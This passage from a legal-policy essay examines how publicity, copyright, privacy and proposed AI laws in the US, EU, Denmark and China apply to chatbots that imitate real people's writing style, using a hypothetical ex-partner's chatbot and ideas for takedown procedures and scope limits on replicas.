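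American law begins with commercial uses of a person's identity. Angwin's complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) quotes section 50 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbids using a living person's "name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice" for advertising or trade without written consent. The statute doesn't list writing style, but it could apply to Grammarly's tool because the tool displayed the experts' names. If the same comments had appeared under the heading "an investigative journalist", Angwin would have had a much weaker case, even if the software had derived them from her articles. Copyright wouldn't easily protect her style either, because it covers only the sentences she wrote.

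California's common law is broader, since it protects a person's "identity". In *White v. Samsung* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed the game show presenter Vanna White to sue over an advertisement showing a robot in a wig and gown beside a letter board, though the advertisement used neither her name nor her actual features. A court could apply the same reasoning to a famous prose style. Applying it to a private person's texting habits would be harder, because few strangers would recognise them. There are also exceptions for works that transform the person's image into something new. The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told Reuters that Meta's chatbots did not seem to do this.

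State laws differ widely in how they protect the dead. California's statute protects people for 70 years after death, but only if their identity had commercial value when they died or because of their death. It therefore helps film stars' estates more than it helps the Crecente family.

The federal NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in April 2025 and still a proposal, would give everyone a right over digital replicas of themselves, lasting up to 70 years after death in some cases. But the 2025 bill defines a replica as a highly realistic version of someone's voice or visual likeness. The Authors Guild supports the bill but has urged Congress to protect authors' names too. That addition would cover another case like Expert Review, but not an imitation that doesn't use the author's name.

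In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending its Copyright Act to ban publishing realistic digital imitations of another person's physical characteristics, such as face or voice, without consent. The proposal covers ordinary people as well as performers, with exceptions for satire and parody. It wouldn't cover a text-only replica, because a style of writing isn't a physical characteristic.

China's internet regulator took a different approach in its draft rules on human-like AI, published in December 2025. They cover public services that simulate a human personality and communication style to interact emotionally with users, including by text. The draft requires a clear notice that the user is dealing with AI, and forbids services that simulate an elderly user's relatives. It is unusual in restricting the replica itself, though its purpose is to protect the user. Other Chinese laws protect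 the person imitated. Under the Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue over misuse of the person's name or likeness, or damage to the person's reputation or privacy. The Personal Information Protection Law lets close relatives request deletion of a dead person's data for their own legitimate interests, unless that person arranged otherwise.

### A former partner's chatbot

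Suppose Ann and Ben separate. Ben puts her messages to him into a retrieval system, calls the result "Ann", and lets six friends chat with it on his laptop. He charges nothing, and everyone knows it is software. The friends ask it why the relationship ended, and it answers in Ann's style, partly with things she told Ben in confidence and partly with things she never said.

The AI Act barely protects her. The friends know they are talking to AI, and the Act's duties for people who use AI systems don't apply to personal, non-professional activity. The New York statute covers her name, but Ben isn't using it for advertising or trade. The NO FAKES bill and the Danish proposal wouldn't protect her because the chatbot has no face or voice. The Chinese draft regulates services offered to the public, and Ben doesn't offer one.

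Ann's rights under the GDPR depend on how widely Ben shares the chatbot. If he keeps it on his laptop for a few friends, he can argue that the household exemption applies. If he posts a public link, he probably loses it, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that the exemption doesn't cover publishing personal data online to an indefinite number of people. Ann could then demand that he stop and erase the data. If Ben used a commercial service, she could also approach the company, which can't rely on his exemption. But she would first have to learn of the chatbot, probably from a friend.

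Older laws may help Ann more than any written for AI. In England, she might sue for misuse of private information if the chatbot repeated intimate facts. In many countries she also owns the copyright in her longer and more original messages, even though Ben has them on his phone. An American appeals court applied this principle in *Salinger v. Random House* (1987), when it blocked a biography that drew heavily on J. D. Salinger's unpublished letters. Both claims concern what Ann wrote or confided. If Ben instructed the chatbot to avoid her secrets and never quote her, it could still express opinions in her manner to her friends, and she could sue over little except false statements that damaged her reputation.

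If Ann had died, her rights under the GDPR and the New York statute would have ended. Her copyright would pass to her heirs and usually last another 70 years. Her parents could therefore have more control over Ben's copies of her messages than over a model that imitates her.

### Takedown notices

A legal duty to remove unauthorised replicas after a notice would at least give families a procedure. The United States already has such a duty for intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Under the Take It Down Act of 2025, platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but the Act covers only visual material. The NO FAKES bill would create a similar procedure for copied voices and likenesses, and extending it to text would require a new definition of a replica. A workable definition could cover systems presented as a particular real person, by name or by other identifying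 details. A definition based on writing style alone would be too broad, since it could catch parody, pastiche and people who happen to write alike.

Even with a good definition, people can send a notice only after the harm has happened. Drew Crecente found the chatbot only because he had kept an alert on his daughter's name for years. Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, told The Washington Post that it wasn't right for a company to ban impersonation and then allow it until someone who had been hurt complained.

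Drew Crecente also demanded that Character.AI block any attempt to re-create the chatbot, which is hard to do well. The NO FAKES bill relies on digital fingerprints, which let a service recognise another upload of the same recording or video. But a chatbot writes new text each time, and another user can rebuild it with a different description. Blocking the name would catch the simplest copies, but would also affect living people who share it. Platforms could instead check new characters that use a real person's full name and photograph before publishing them. That would probably have stopped the Crecente chatbot, but it would not have affected Ben's.

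Notices can also be abused, for example by a politician who wants a satirical chatbot removed. Family and friends may disagree about a replica of someone who has died, as Mazurenko's did. A fair procedure would need a way to contest a removal and a rule about who speaks for the dead, starting with any instructions they left.

### Limits on what a replica may do alone

If the target has agreed to a replica, the remaining problem is how much it may do in their name. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compare it with a power of attorney, which lets one person make decisions for another. The comparison is useful because a power of attorney has a defined scope. Someone could let a replica arrange meetings and draft condolences, but require approval before it sends the condolences or agrees to spend money.

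A court can also hold an attorney responsible, but not a replica, so someone else has to answer for a replica that insults a client or promises a discount. The operator is the obvious candidate, since the operator decides where to use the replica and can switch it off. When the operator isn't the target, holding the operator responsible would also prevent a company from blaming its model's mistakes on the person the model imitates.

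In most legal systems, an ordinary power of attorney ends when the person who gave it dies. If the same rule applied to replicas, a memorial chatbot could recount what someone said but not make new decisions for them, endorse products or tell the family how to divide an inheritance. The rule would have prevented the grandmother's food advertisements in Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's scenario. But a replica can easily move from recounting to deciding. If a grandchild asks whether to leave university, a language model will readily generate an answer even if the grandparent never heard the question. The replica could show the real passages on which it bases an answer and indicate when there are none, though this would somewhat weaken the illusion of talking to the person.

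These limits are easiest to impose on companies that sell replicas. They would have little effect on someone like Ben, who can run an open model on his own computer without anyone holding him accountable until Ann finds out.
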